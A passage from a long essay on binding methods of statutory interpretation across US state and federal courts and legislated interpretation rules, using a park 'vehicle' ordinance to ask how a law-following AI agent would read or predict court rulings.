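Oregon's judges used to read statutes in whatever way seemed to suit the case. In *Oregon as a Laboratory of Statutory Interpretation*, Jack Landau (2011), then a justice of the Oregon Supreme Court, calls this a "cooked-pasta" approach, in which lawyers threw text, history and dictionaries at the court and hoped something would stick. He recalls that the court refused in one case to rewrite a statute to avoid an absurd result, but rewrote one for that reason in another.

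The court ended this in 1993, in *Portland General Electric v. Bureau of Labor and Industries*, usually called *PGE*. The dispute was about whether an employee could use paid sick leave during parental leave. Neither side had raised the question of method, but the justices unanimously announced a test for all future cases:

1. Read the words in context, together with related provisions and the canons that concern how language works.
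2. If the legislature's intent is still unclear, and only then, read the legislative history.
3. If it remains unclear after that, turn to general maxims, such as the rule of lenity, which favours the defendant when a criminal statute is ambiguous.

If Oregon judges read the park ordinance this way, they would probably stop at the first step, because an ordinary reader would call a working army truck a vehicle. They would not read the council's minutes, so the truck would have to stay out even if the minutes showed that the council welcomed military displays.

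The court kept this test for 16 years, and by the end only one of the justices who had announced it was still on the court. Gluck found 20 dissents that discussed the test, none of which disputed that it applied. Judges also followed it when they disliked the result. In *Young v. State of Oregon* (1999), the Oregon Court of Appeals considered an overtime law that covered state employees but did not exempt the state's white-collar staff. The state argued that the legislature had made a mistake, and the trial judge agreed. The appeals court reversed, saying it was "constrained to apply" the *PGE* test. One of its judges complained that following *PGE* had produced "patently silly results", but accepted that the test was authoritative.

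Gluck combined her own count of how far the Oregon Supreme Court went beyond the text with two earlier counts by Steven Johansen and Wilsey (2008).

| Period | Cases | Used legislative history | Reached general maxims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 1998 | 137 | 33 (24%) | 11 (8%) |
| 1999 to 2006 | 150 | 9 (6%) | 0 |
| 2006 to May 2009 | 35 | 6 (17%) | 1 (3%) |

In the five years before *PGE*, by contrast, the court went straight to legislative history or to maxims of the third kind in 71 of 105 relevant cases, sometimes even after declaring the text clear.

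The test clearly changed what the justices wrote. But its wording was the same in 1993 and 2006, and the court used legislative history about four times as often in the first period as in the second. In 1994, nobody could have predicted from the three steps alone how often the court would find a text clear enough to stop. Gluck suggests that the decline may have occurred because legislators drafted more carefully, or because the justices analysed the text more thoroughly or became readier to persuade themselves that it was clear.

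Judges could also agree on the steps and still disagree about the answer. Landau gives the example of a 2007 case about a statute that let a city annex land "surrounded by" its boundaries. The city wanted one of two adjoining parcels. Its boundary ran around the pair, but not all the way around the parcel it wanted. Both sides applied the same principles of interpretation, but the majority held that the parcel was not surrounded, and the dissenters could not see how anyone would find that reading persuasive.

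### What Gaines changed

In 2001 the Oregon legislature passed a statute that invited courts to consider legislative history more freely, but the Oregon Supreme Court did not address the change until *State v. Gaines* (2009). Judges now have to consider any legislative history that a party offers, even if the text seems clear. They decide how much weight to give it, and they give it none if the text can have only one meaning. They still turn to general maxims of interpretation last.

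*Gaines* had an immediate effect on opinions. By February 2010, the Oregon Supreme Court had looked at legislative history in 15 of the 16 cases in which it cited *Gaines*. The effect on results is harder to see. In *State v. Kelly*, a driver asked the Oregon Court of Appeals to reconsider its ruling on how to signal a turn because it had not discussed the legislative history he relied on. He thought this history showed that the law required drivers to signal for a certain time rather than a certain distance. The court agreed to reconsider, rewrote part of the opinion and kept the same result.

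Under the new rule, veterans could at least show the judges any town minutes that supported their case. They would still have to argue that "vehicle" can reasonably be read to exclude a working truck.

Oregon's framework remains in force. The Oregon Supreme Court's *State v. Fernandez* (2026), issued on 30 April, applies the *PGE* test as *Gaines* modified it. A week earlier, the Oregon Supreme Court (2026) used the same approach to decide whether a trailer is a "vehicle" under a criminal statute, considering the text in context along with any helpful legislative history. According to Casemine's *Oregon Case Commentaries* (2026), the court held that trailers count as vehicles under that statute and that the commentary on the state's criminal code can be decisive. An agent with a question about trailers in an Oregon park could follow the same steps, but it could not just copy the answer, because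 the ruling is about a different law.

### Divided courts in Wisconsin and Michigan

Oregon's justices seldom disagreed. Of the 59 statutory opinions that Gluck examined from the few years before *Gaines*, 53 were unanimous. Wisconsin and Michigan are harder tests, because their justices openly disagreed about which method was right.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court announced its method in *State ex rel. Kalal v. Circuit Court* (2004). Judges start with the text and may use outside sources, such as legislative history, only if they find it ambiguous. Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson had long wanted the court to settle on a consistent method, but she preferred one that considered all the evidence together. She and Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, who shared her view, mostly accepted *Kalal* anyway. Of 18 cases from 2008 and early 2009 that named it as the governing framework, they joined eight without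 comment, wrote separately about narrower points in nine, and objected to the framework itself in only one. In one of the nine, Abrahamson argued that dictionary definitions of "sport" and "team" could not settle whether cheerleading was a team sport in the ordinary sense.

Their acceptance had limits. Gluck found five opinions in which the same two justices started with the text and then consulted outside sources without calling the text ambiguous. Even so, judges who have lost the argument about method behave very differently in Wisconsin than on the U.S. Supreme Court.

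In Michigan the fight over method was also political. In 1998 and 1999 the governor nominated four self-described textualists to the seven-member supreme court. They established a text-first method and rejected the rule that lets judges avoid absurd results. They also sent cases back to lower courts solely because those courts had used the wrong method. One justice wrote an opinion for a unanimous court using the official method, then reached the same result through purposivist reasoning in a concurrence to her own opinion.

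The Michigan textualists treated the new method as a reason to reopen old results. According to figures Gluck cites, the court overruled 61 precedents between 2000 and 2005, compared with 18 in the previous five years. In 2008, the textualist chief justice lost his seat to a challenger who had campaigned against his way of reading statutes. The new purposivist majority reheard a case that the court had decided two days before its membership changed and reversed the outcome, still using the text-first framework. In another case, the new chief justice argued that tools of interpretation should not bind as holdings do, but only one colleague joined that part of her opinion.

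After control of Michigan's court changed, the court kept the method, at least at first, but reached a different result. That counts against the hope that a binding method will make decisions predictable. Gluck's evidence for Wisconsin and Michigan ends in 2009 and early 2010, so an agent working in either state should look for newer rulings before relying on these frameworks.

### Modified textualism

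Gluck calls the method these states share "modified textualism". It ranks the evidence in a fixed order, with text first, legislative history second and substantive canons last. Substantive canons, such as the rule of lenity, favour a certain kind of result, whereas textual canons are about how people use words.

Scalia would have objected to the second step, since he rejected legislative history altogether. Textualists like him also use substantive canons fairly freely, while the Michigan court regards them as a way of biasing the result. Gluck argues that the state version is still textualism, because clear text always overrides evidence of purpose. She thinks purposivists can accept it too, since it gives legislative history an official place. Her preliminary survey suggested that a majority of state courts may use the first two steps, though New York and the District of Columbia do not.

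Modified textualism settles some of the choices that "use textualism" leaves open, including when an agent should consult legislative history and what it should do if the history does not help. But a ranking of sources helps only after a reader has decided whether the text is clear, so modified textualism would not have settled *Bostock*, where the justices disagreed at the first step, about how to read the text.

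### Results without methods at the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court gives its past readings of a statute more weight than most precedents, because Congress can amend the statute if it disagrees. It does not give the same weight to its past statements about method. In *CBOCS West v. Humphries* (2008), the Court held that a civil rights statute protects people against retaliation, following a 1969 ruling on a neighbouring provision. The 1969 Court had paid much less attention to text than the 2008 Court did, but the 2008 Court reasoned that precedent deserves respect even if interpretive methods have changed since.

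Gluck can only guess why the states differ. One possible reason is that state supreme courts supervise many trial judges, and a standard procedure saves those judges time. Another is that many state judges face elections, and announcing a method in advance gives them some protection when they make an unpopular decision.

Gluck found one federal exception. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a regulator could treat all the polluting equipment in a plant as a single source. The Court set out a test for all disputes over an agency's reading of a statute it administers. Judges would first ask whether the statute settled the question and, if it did not, would accept any reasonable reading by the agency. Courts then applied the test far beyond pollution law, so Gluck counted it as a methodological precedent. William Eskridge and Connor Raso disagreed because, they argued,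 the justices did not treat it as binding in practice.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the forty-year-old *Chevron* test, holding that judges must use independent judgment and may not defer to an agency just because a statute is ambiguous. The change put in doubt every ruling that had relied on *Chevron*, but the Court kept those rulings in force. *Chevron Stare Decisis in a Post-Loper Bright World* (Nash, 2025) quotes the Court's statement that their holdings are "still subject to statutory stare decisis despite our change in interpretive methodology".

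An agent should therefore store a ruling's result and its method separately. A factory can still rely on the 1984 ruling about polluting equipment. But the factory can no longer expect a court to accept the agency's reading of a different word in the same statute just because that reading is reasonable.

The separation is hard to apply to many rulings from the *Chevron* years because they held only that an agency's reading was reasonable, not that it was the best one. It is unclear what happens to those rulings if the agency later changes its reading. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026) lists the force of old statutory rulings among the questions that *Loper Bright* left unresolved.

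Even the Court's statements about the status of its own methods are poor evidence of what it will do. In *Loper Bright* it described canons of construction as precedents. *Overruling Chevron Without a Coherent Theory of Statutory Interpretation* (2024) objects that the Court does not usually treat them that way and creates new ones all the time.

### Should rulings on method bind?

The argument for binding courts to a method is mostly about coordination. There are more than 250 federal appeals judges, and the parties to a case don't learn which of them will hear it until after filing their written arguments. Without a common method, lawyers can't know which arguments to make. In Oregon, where courts share a method, many lawyers write their briefs in three parts. Shepherd gives the example of a bill that would let tribal police enforce Oregon law outside tribal lands. If it passed, officers,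 prosecutors, defendants and judges would all know which method to use to interpret it.

Gluck also argues from fairness. She supposes that two people bring identical contract claims in the same courthouse on the same day. In one case the court applies a rule against outside evidence of what the parties agreed, and in the other it doesn't. She expects both would mind, even if somebody assured them the results would be the same. Courts already accept binding rules for reading contracts and wills, so she asks why statutes should be different.

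Sydney Foster, who made an early case for binding effect in 2008, thought that a court adopting a binding method should stop treating its older results as binding. Gluck disagrees, citing evidence from the states. Oregon left its old rulings alone and had a smooth transition. Michigan reopened many of its rulings, which led to a fight that carried over into an election. *Loper Bright*, like Oregon, left older rulings in place.

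In *Against Methodological Stare Decisis*, Criddle and Staszewski (2014) argue against binding courts to one method. They say that we don't know enough about how Congress expects courts to read its statutes to choose one, and that those expectations have almost certainly changed over time. A method that suits the statutes of 2010 could lead courts to misread those of 1950. They also think it is riskier to bind courts to a method for reading all statutes than to an interpretation of a single statute.

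Oregon is a good example of the problem. The *PGE* court justified its test with a statute that tells judges to pursue the legislature's intention. Landau, a judge who supports giving interpretive methods binding effect, points out that the statute dates from 1864 and that Oregon judges did not begin to look for intention in legislative history until the 1890s at the earliest. If the court had applied its own test to the statute, it might have found that the legislature never meant to authorise the test.

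The objection is strongest for old statutes, whose drafters could not have known what method judges would later adopt. It is weaker for new ones, because legislators can write with a known method in mind. There is some anecdotal evidence that Oregon's legislators drafted more carefully after *PGE*.

A binding method can also preserve bad rules. Landau calls the order *PGE* brought "largely superficial", because the court sorted the existing rules into three groups without asking whether they made sense. Under one of those rules, courts assume that legislators never repeat themselves. But lawyers have deliberately repeated themselves since at least the fourteenth century, when cautious English drafters wrote the same thing in French, English and Latin.

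Some scholars go further and prefer that judges disagree about method. Ethan Leib and Michael Serota argue that judges with different methods have to engage with one another and so reach better decisions. Landau replies that most cases are too easy for that to matter. He cites an analysis of two federal appeals judges with sharply opposed theories, Frank Easterbrook and Richard Posner, which found that they disagreed only 2 per cent of the time. He is probably right about easy cases, but if the choice of method seldom changes the answer, then binding courts to one method will also seldom make the answer more predictable.

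Gluck concedes that being able to predict a court's method doesn't mean being able to predict its results, and that Oregon's results may be as hard to predict as before. The better-supported benefit of a binding method is that people know in advance which arguments and documents the judges will consider.

### What an agent can read off past opinions

Suppose an agent in Oregon finds a 2005 opinion in which the court called a statute's text clear and refused to look at committee reports. If its principal asks about the same provision, the agent should normally follow the result, because the Oregon court has held that a new method does not reopen old rulings. If the question is about another statute, the refusal is out of date, because *Gaines* would now require the judges to consider committee reports if a party offered them. An agent that learned from decades of Oregon opinions but ignored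 their dates could easily conclude that judges there rarely read legislative history.

Whether a statement about method binds judges also varies from court to court. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote in *Kalal* that judges must find a statute ambiguous before they consult outside sources, it bound every judge in the state. The same sentence in a US Supreme Court opinion would show only what the justices who signed it preferred, and a later majority could ignore it without overruling anything.

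Opinions are less useful for predicting whether judges will find a new text clear. The steps do not define how much doubt makes a text unclear, and the dispute over the annexed land shows that judges who agree on everything else can disagree about this. An agent also cannot safely infer from an opinion why a court reached its result, because a judge with a compulsory framework has good reason to present every decision as the product of its steps.

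An agent in Oregon could therefore tell the veterans with some confidence to show a judge the ordinance and any related provisions first, and then the minutes if they help. It should be much less confident about whether the judge would let the truck in.

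## Can a legislature dictate the method?

Oregon's judges wrote their own test for reading statutes, but a legislature can also try to set the method by passing a legislated interpretation rule, a statute that tells courts how to read other statutes. Jacob Scott was the first to catalogue these rules, in *Codified Canons and the Common Law of Interpretation* (2010), and documented them in all fifty US states, according to *Methodological Stare Decisis and Intersystemic Statutory Interpretation in the Choice-of-Law Context* (2015). Scott did not examine how courts responded to the rules, but Gluck did and found that judges often worked around those they disliked.

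### Definitions, canons and methods

Most legislated rules of interpretation cause little trouble. A federal statute provides that plural words include the singular, and that "county" includes a parish, Louisiana's name for a county. In Connecticut's code, "farming" covers raising oysters and making maple syrup but not growing cannabis. If the town council had defined "vehicle" to include or exclude vehicles on permanent display, the agent could answer the veterans without a theory of interpretation.

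Other rules favour a broad or a narrow reading. Ohio's code requires courts to read "liberally" any remedial law, meaning one that helps people obtain justice for a wrong. Michigan's courts read remedial laws that way only as a last resort. Many state legislatures have abolished either the rule of lenity or the old presumption that statutes should disturb judge-made law as little as possible. Gluck concluded from a preliminary look at all fifty states that courts in many of them went on applying both.

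Some legislatures have tried to settle the main dispute, which is how far judges may look beyond the text. Congress did this for a single statute in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which lets courts treat only one named memorandum as legislative history. Connecticut, Texas and Oregon have rules of this sort for their whole codes. *Congressional Rules of Interpretation* argues that judges should give Congress's rules the full force of law, but warns that judges may dismiss the rules as advice, partly because they often end up in the small-print notes to the US Code. An agent that loaded only a statute's numbered sections could miss them.

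### Connecticut restores the plain-meaning rule

*State v. Courchesne* (2003) was a death penalty case about a double murder. The Connecticut Supreme Court had to decide whether both killings, or only one, had to be especially cruel before a jury could consider a death sentence. The justices also used the case to abandon, by five votes to two, the plain-meaning rule, which bars judges from looking at legislative history and other outside evidence unless the text is ambiguous.

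The majority in *State v. Courchesne* replaced the plain meaning rule with a sliding scale. The Connecticut Supreme Court (2003) explained in a later case, quoting *Courchesne*, that the more strongly the text supports a meaning, the more persuasive the outside evidence must be to defeat it. Justice Zarella, dissenting in *Courchesne*, called the majority's opinion "nothing short of breathtaking" and objected that it had also failed to apply the rule of lenity, with a man's life at stake.

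Within two weeks, a legislator introduced a bill to overturn the new method. When a senator asked what authority the legislature had to tell the court how to read its laws, a chair of the judiciary committee answered, "We are the law." By June the legislature had restored the plain-meaning rule as section 1-2z of the state's statutes. Under that section, judges must start with the text and its relationship to other statutes. If the meaning is then "plain and unambiguous" and the result is not "absurd or unworkable", they may not consider "extratextual evidence".

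The court did not apply the section until June 2004. It kept citing *Courchesne* as the right approach to ambiguous statutes, and it found many statutes ambiguous. In 2008, 38 cases raised the question of whether section 1-2z applied, and the justices found ambiguity and looked beyond the text in 27 of them. Gluck concluded that the rule had almost no practical effect.

More recent cases suggest that it has had some. In *Seramonte Associates, LLC v. Hamden*, which the court decided in 2022, a company had sent a tax form before the 2016 deadline, but the town's assessor received it afterward. The law required owners to "submit" the form by 1 June, and the majority held that "submit" plainly meant deliver. Ecker pointed out that a standard dictionary defines "submit" as "to send", and that courts elsewhere had read it that way. He found the word ambiguous and consulted the legislative history,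 which showed that the legislature had moved the deadline from November to June so that assessors would have the information in time. He therefore agreed with the majority that the company had missed the deadline.

Ecker thought section 1-2z could not keep judges' policy views out of their decisions, because it "merely moves the field of play" to the question whether a text is ambiguous. He cited *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), in which Farnsworth and colleagues found that people who strongly preferred one reading on policy grounds were more likely to call the statute unambiguous.

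A year later the justices could not agree on whether a "municipal clerk" had to collect absentee ballots from drop boxes in person. One opinion held that the words plainly included anyone the clerk chose to send, and another that they plainly meant the clerk or, in some circumstances, a sworn assistant. Ecker (2023), in *Cohen v. Rossi*, thought this disagreement between two careful colleagues was good evidence that the words were not plain. The legislative history mattered because it explained why the legislature had deleted a reference to the "clerk's designee" in 2021. The deleted passage was about police escorts, and the record of the hearings showed that the aim was to drop the escort, not to stop clerks from sending staff. Without that history, the deletion looks like a decision that clerks must go themselves.

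So the justices now argue first about whether a text is ambiguous, as the legislature wanted, and some of them stop there. That is a real change from *Courchesne*, but an agent still could not predict from section 1-2z alone whether a judge would look at the town council's minutes. *An Act Concerning Statutory Interpretation* (2025), a bill that two senators introduced in the Connecticut General Assembly, would add to the section that courts must give no special weight to a state agency's view of a law.

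### Texas and Delaware refuse

The Texas legislature wanted judges to look at more evidence. Under section 311.023 of the state's Government Code, a court may consider a statute's object, its legislative history and the consequences of a reading, "whether or not the statute is considered ambiguous on its face".

In *Boykin v. State* (1991), the Court of Criminal Appeals, Texas's highest court for criminal cases, declined to follow the section. It held that judges may look at legislative history only if the text is ambiguous or would lead to absurd results, because the text is the only thing the legislators adopted. It also said that the separation of powers forbids a legislature to dictate judges' "subjective thoughts" by passing statutes on interpretation.

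*Boykin* bound the lower courts too, and so took away a choice that the legislature had given them. One could defend the court's own refusal to use the section, because "may" doesn't require a judge to use it. Gluck found that some lower courts got around *Boykin* by calling a statute ambiguous whenever the two sides read it in opposite ways. The Texas Supreme Court, which hears civil cases, often cited the section in a footnote and then declined to use it.

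Delaware's highest court went furthest in resisting legislative control over interpretation. After it ruled that a convicted rapist serving a life sentence could have a conditional release date, the legislature passed a law that overturned the ruling and forbade judges to "interpret" statutes whose text is clear. The court struck down that law in *Evans v. State* (2005), partly because it intruded on judges' power to say what the law is.

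The Texas judges and the Connecticut majority both believed that judges should choose the method of interpretation. The Texas judges were textualists resisting a rule that favoured legislative history, while the Connecticut majority were purposivists resisting a rule that favoured text.

### Oregon's amendment and the problem of reading a code

The amendment Oregon's legislature passed in 2001 lets a court consider only the legislative history the parties supply, and requires the court to give that history the weight it "considers to be appropriate".

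The amendment's words do not contradict the Oregon Supreme Court's text-first test, because a judge who never reaches the legislative history can say that no weight was appropriate. The amendment's purpose appears only in its legislative history, where a staff summary named the court's test and a lawyer from the attorney general's office testified that every dispute over a statute would now require research into the debates. For eight years the supreme court ignored requests to apply the amendment, and lower courts assumed that the old test still stood. When the justices considered the amendment in *State v. Gaines* (2009), its text seemed clear, so they had to make an exception to their test to read its history and decide whether it allowed courts to consult the history of clear statutes.

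A legislated rule of interpretation is itself a statute, so someone has to interpret it before applying it. In Oregon the answer depended on the method, since a textualist would have said that the amendment changed nothing and an intentionalist would have said that it changed the test. Connecticut's supreme court faced a similar question in 2007, when it held that the word "text" in section 1-2z was ambiguous and used the section's legislative history to interpret it. An agent therefore needs a method before it reads the interpretation statute, and the instruction "follow the local interpretation statute" does not supply one. Often the choice of method won't matter. For example, an agent using any method would conclude that Texas judges are allowed to consider legislative history.

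### Codes in other countries

Several other countries have enacted rules for interpreting all their statutes. The table paraphrases four of these rules and shows how each would apply to the truck if it covered the park ordinance.

| Rule | What judges must do | May the truck stand in the park? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Acts Interpretation Act 1901, section 15AA | Prefer the reading that best achieves the law's purpose | Yes, if "vehicle" can be read to exclude a memorial |
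| Singapore, Interpretation Act, section 9A | Prefer a reading that promotes the law's purpose over one that does not | Yes, on the same condition |
| New Zealand, Legislation Act 2019, section 10 | Find the meaning from the text and in the light of purpose and context | Unclear |
| Spain, Civil Code, Article 3 | Read the words in their proper sense, in relation to context, legislative background and present social conditions, attending above all to spirit and purpose | Probably |

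Spain's article includes elements of all four methods. It mentions the words, the legislative background that an intentionalist would study and the present-day conditions that a dynamic interpreter cares about, but it puts purpose first. Without that ranking, a Spanish judge deciding the truck case would face the same two-against-two split as before. New Zealand's rule requires judges to consider both text and purpose but does not settle the hardest question, whether text or purpose wins when they conflict.

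These countries' courts were also slow to accept such rules. Gluck cites research finding that Australia's High Court took ten years to firmly adopt a legislated rule as its method, that Singapore's courts took some time to apply theirs in the right spirit, and that New Zealand's courts long failed to apply an earlier rule consistently. She thinks a period of struggle may give way to a settled arrangement, as it did there. But a comparative study she quotes found little evidence that legislated rules have had very positive effects in the many countries that have tried them.

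### Rosenkranz's federal rules

Nicholas Rosenkranz proposed in *Federal Rules of Statutory Interpretation* (2002) that Congress should enact a general code of interpretive method for the federal courts, similar to the existing federal rules of evidence. He argued that the Constitution requires a few interpretive rules and forbids a few others. The rest are judge-made law, which Congress can replace like any other judge-made law. He also described statutes as "strings of words" whose meaning depends on how somebody reads them. If that is right, a legislature that controls the words but not the method can't be sure what it is enacting.

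The main objection is that interpretation belongs to the courts. The Supreme Court declared in 1803 that it is for judges to say what the law is, and the Delaware court quoted that line when it struck down its legislature's rule. Some scholars object more narrowly. Linda Jellum accepts definitions, and accepts instructions that apply to one statute, but thinks general instructions on how to construe statutes are probably unconstitutional. Manning would let Congress legislate most interpretive rules but not one ordering courts to use legislative history, which Congress never enacted.

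The broad objection would also bar legislatures from telling judges how to read contracts. Legislatures already do this through commercial codes that most American lawyers take for granted, and judges comply. The objection is especially hard for courts like Texas's Court of Criminal Appeals to defend, because they treat their own statements about method as binding law, and a legislature can normally override judge-made law. Gluck finds it hard to see why method should be an exception. Manning's version is more persuasive because it rests on a rule about how laws are made, not on the idea that the subject belongs to judges.

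The Texas judges refused to follow their legislature's interpretive code, even though they described themselves as its faithful agents. Federal textualists describe themselves in much the same way, and many scholars had assumed that they would therefore obey a code from Congress. The Texas refusal makes that assumption less safe, though it does not show what the US Supreme Court would do.

### When judges don't follow the code

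Suppose the veterans' park is in Texas, breaking the ordinance is a crime, and both section 311.023 and *Boykin* apply to town ordinances. Under the section, a judge could consider the quiet and safety the ban was meant to protect, and might let the truck in. Under *Boykin*, a judge who thought "vehicle" was clear would apply the text alone and keep the truck out.

There is a good case for following the section. It is enacted law, and an agent built to obey the law should not help judges disregard it. Anyone can look it up, but only a lawyer is likely to know that courts don't apply it. Judges refused to apply it because of a constitutional power that an agent does not have. Courts can also suddenly stop resisting. A lawyer who told clients in 2005 that Oregon's amendment had no practical effect would have been right only until 2009.

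On the other hand, the courts will decide whether the veterans pay a fine. Judges also have authority to say what the code means and whether it is valid, so an agent that follows *Boykin* is following law too. Section 311.023 is addressed to "a court", and an agent is not a court. The best evidence for following the courts comes from federal judges, who are in roughly the agent's position because they must sometimes apply state law but cannot change it. When the Texas code and the Texas courts disagreed, the federal appeals court for the region followed the courts. It cited parts of the code that Texas judges accepted but left out the part on legislative history. The federal appeals court that covers Oregon likewise assumed that the old test survived the 2001 amendment.

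The case for following the courts is strongest when the highest court has openly rejected the rule, as in Delaware and in Texas criminal cases. An agent there should follow the court, and tell the veterans that the code points the other way in case they want to challenge the ruling. If the court has said nothing about the rule, as in Oregon before 2009, the code is still law. The agent should then work out the answer both ways and, if the answers differ, report both rather than treat the court's silence as a decision.

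Even in Texas, the instruction to "follow the courts" is incomplete, because one court may disagree with another about the method. If a trial judge thinks the ordinance is ambiguous because the veterans and their neighbours disagree about it, the judge might well read the council's minutes. The Court of Criminal Appeals might later hold that the judge should not have read them.

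## Can an agent follow the court that would decide?

If a Texas trial judge would read the council's minutes but the state's highest criminal court would not, an agent told to follow the courts needs to know which court to follow. There are also two ways to follow a court, and the agent needs to know which one to use.

The agent could apply the court's method itself. In Oregon it would read the ordinance in context, then any helpful minutes, and then draw its own conclusion. Or it could predict the court's answer from past rulings, the judges' records and anything else that helps, and act on that answer even if it disagrees.

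Suppose the agent works through Oregon's steps and concludes that a truck on a pedestal is not a vehicle, but it also knows that the same judges have ruled against every truck, trailer and tractor in earlier cases. If it borrows the judges' method, it books the truck, but if it predicts their ruling, it refuses. Borrowing the method only works if the court has a fairly stable one, as some state courts do. Prediction can work even if the judges change methods from case to case, provided their results follow some pattern.

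*Law-Following AI 1* gives an early definition in which the AI system complies with laws "using legal interpretative techniques", which fits an agent that interprets the law for itself. The idea of predicting what a court would decide is much older.

### Holmes's bad man

Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on Massachusetts's highest court, gave the idea its best-known form in "The Path of the Law" (1897). He suggested looking at the law as a bad man would, who cares only about what will happen to him. Such a man wants to know what the Massachusetts courts are likely to do, and has no interest in ethical principles or deductions from axioms. Holmes wrote that he used "law" to mean "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". *The Descending Trail* (1997), a lecture, lists this prediction theory first among four closely related ideas that make up Holmes's view of law.

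O'Keefe and colleagues find it more intuitively appealing to have AI agents act on such predictions than to leave them to their own judgement. An agent that reasons for itself might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. It might also conclude that the law gives no answer, whereas a court can give an authoritative one. They add that even if Holmes was wrong about what law is, people who are unsure of the law may still be justified in acting on a prediction. Lawfare's workshop report also treats predicting judgments as a crucial task for law-following agents.

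A law-following agent can't predict exactly as the bad man does, though. He would consider whether he could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or get a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues would forbid an agent to count on any of these, because they affect who wins but not whether the act was legal. They compare the agent to a federal judge who has to apply state law but finds no clear state ruling. The judge makes an *Erie* guess, which is a prediction of how the state's highest court would rule, and it would clearly be improper to base that guess on a justice's willingness to take bribes. So the agent should predict what an honest court with all the evidence would decide.

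### Which court?

A dispute about the truck would begin before a trial judge and would probably end there. Suppose the trial judge is 70 per cent likely to rule against the truck, the state supreme court is only 20 per cent likely to do so, and 5 in every 100 such disputes reach the supreme court. The chance that the final ruling goes against the truck is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 67.5 per cent. The bad man would therefore not book the truck, but an agent that went by the supreme court's likely ruling would.

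Courts at different levels might well differ like this. In *Hierarchy and Heterogeneity* (2012), the law professor Aaron-Andrew Bruhl argued that they should, because they differ in rank, resources and democratic pedigree, which depends partly on how their judges are chosen. Desai notes in *Heterogeneity, Legislative History, and the Costs of Litigation* that this raises the question of whether lower federal courts should rely on legislative history. A trial judge with a heavy caseload has less time to study it than a supreme court justice.

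Federal courts at different levels interpret statutes differently. Bruhl (2018), in *Statutory Interpretation and the Rest of the Iceberg*, studied 40 years of cases from all three levels. Every level had moved towards textualist tools, but the shift was smaller in lower courts. Some differences between the Supreme Court and the lower courts remained even after he accounted for the Supreme Court choosing its own cases. An agent that learned about judges from Supreme Court opinions would therefore tend to overestimate how textualist a trial judge is.

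Lower courts respond to the Supreme Court, sometimes more than the justices may have intended. Bruhl (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Interpretive Change*, cites the rule of the last antecedent, under which a qualifying phrase normally applies only to the words just before it. After the Supreme Court cited the rule a few times in recent decades, lower courts began using it much more. But a lower court may also keep a tool because it saves work. Bruhl thinks *Chevron* mattered more in the lower courts partly because deferring to an agency was easier than writing a long opinion on what the statute meant.

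The best default is to follow the highest court with power over the question. Other courts have to follow its rulings, and federal judges applying state law already try to rule as the state's highest court would. Bush (2023), a federal appeals judge, describes his task on such questions as "to defer and to predict". But the veterans may not be able to afford two appeals, so if the agent expects the trial judge to disagree with the highest court, it should warn them before it books anything.

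### When one system reads another's statutes

The park ordinance is local law, but a federal court might have to interpret it, for example if the veterans claimed that the ban violated their right to free speech. The judge would first have to decide what the ordinance forbids, and might use either federal methods of interpretation or the state's.

The *Erie* guess takes its name from *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). Harry Tompkins sued a railroad after something sticking out of a train hit him. The Supreme Court held that state law, as the state's own courts understood it, governed his claim, and that federal courts could not develop their own general law for such cases. It is less clear whether a state's "law" includes its method of reading statutes.

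Gluck (2011), in *Intersystemic Statutory Interpretation*, illustrates the problem with a Michigan statute on injuries. Michigan's supreme court has rejected the rule that lets judges avoid absurd results, but federal courts often use that rule on federal statutes. If Michigan's method counts as law, a federal court can't use the rule when it reads the Michigan statute. Gluck thinks federal courts should follow Michigan's method, since they already follow state rules for reading contracts and trusts. But after examining a decade of cases, she concluded that federal courts routinely bypassed state methods for reading statutes and often cited the US Supreme Court instead.

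Bruhl (2022), in *Interpreting State Statutes in Federal Court*, agreed with her about what federal judges should do but not about what they were doing. In one of his searches he found 118 relevant appeals decisions from 2000 to 2019. In 69 of them the judges said expressly that state methods controlled, and in another 22 they cited state authorities on method, a total of 77 per cent. They cited federal authorities in 10 and never said that federal methods controlled. Bruhl attributes most of the exceptions to inattention. A judge who cites a federal case to show that interpretation starts with the text has probably not noticed there was a choice to make. Bruhl's systematic count is better evidence of general practice than a set of examples, though he did not check whether the judges applied the state methods correctly.

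The same method can still lead to different answers in state and federal court. The federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania has said that when state law has two sensible readings, it should choose the one that restricts liability, until the state's highest court decides otherwise. A state judge doesn't have that reason to choose the narrower reading. A federal judge who is very unsure can also send the question to the state's highest court. An agent can't do that, but it can ask the town clerk.

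State courts have more freedom when they read federal statutes. Gluck explains that the US Supreme Court has not given them a binding general method, so most feel free to choose from a wide range of principles. A state court and the federal appeals court for the same region can therefore read the same federal statute differently. Some rules do bind state courts. Pohlman's *State-Federal Borrowing in Statutory Interpretation* gives the example of the Dictionary Act, in which Congress defined common terms for all its statutes.

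State courts may interpret their own statutes by their own methods, but Pohlman found that they frequently borrow federal methods, even when the state has a rule on the point. For example, textualist state judges often cite *Bostock* to explain what textualism is. State courts also differ in how they interpret other states' statutes. According to Bruhl, an Oregon appeals court uses the methods of the state that passed the statute, while Connecticut's supreme court has used its own.

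For the truck, the agent should normally start from the interpretive methods of the state where the park is, whether the dispute goes to a state or a federal court.

### The law on which day?

Suppose the agent books the truck in May and a neighbour's lawsuit reaches the state supreme court two years later. By then the court may have new judges or a new method.

Bruhl's 2025 article sets out four ways to handle a change of method. He imagines that a court has used its old method to hold that a skateboard is not a "vehicle" under a particular statute.

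1. The new method applies only to statutes that the legislature passes after the change.
2. The new method applies to every statute, but the skateboard ruling stands.
3. The new method applies to every statute, and courts must consider skateboards afresh.
4. Courts also reopen finished cases, so that people might have to give back damages they won years ago.

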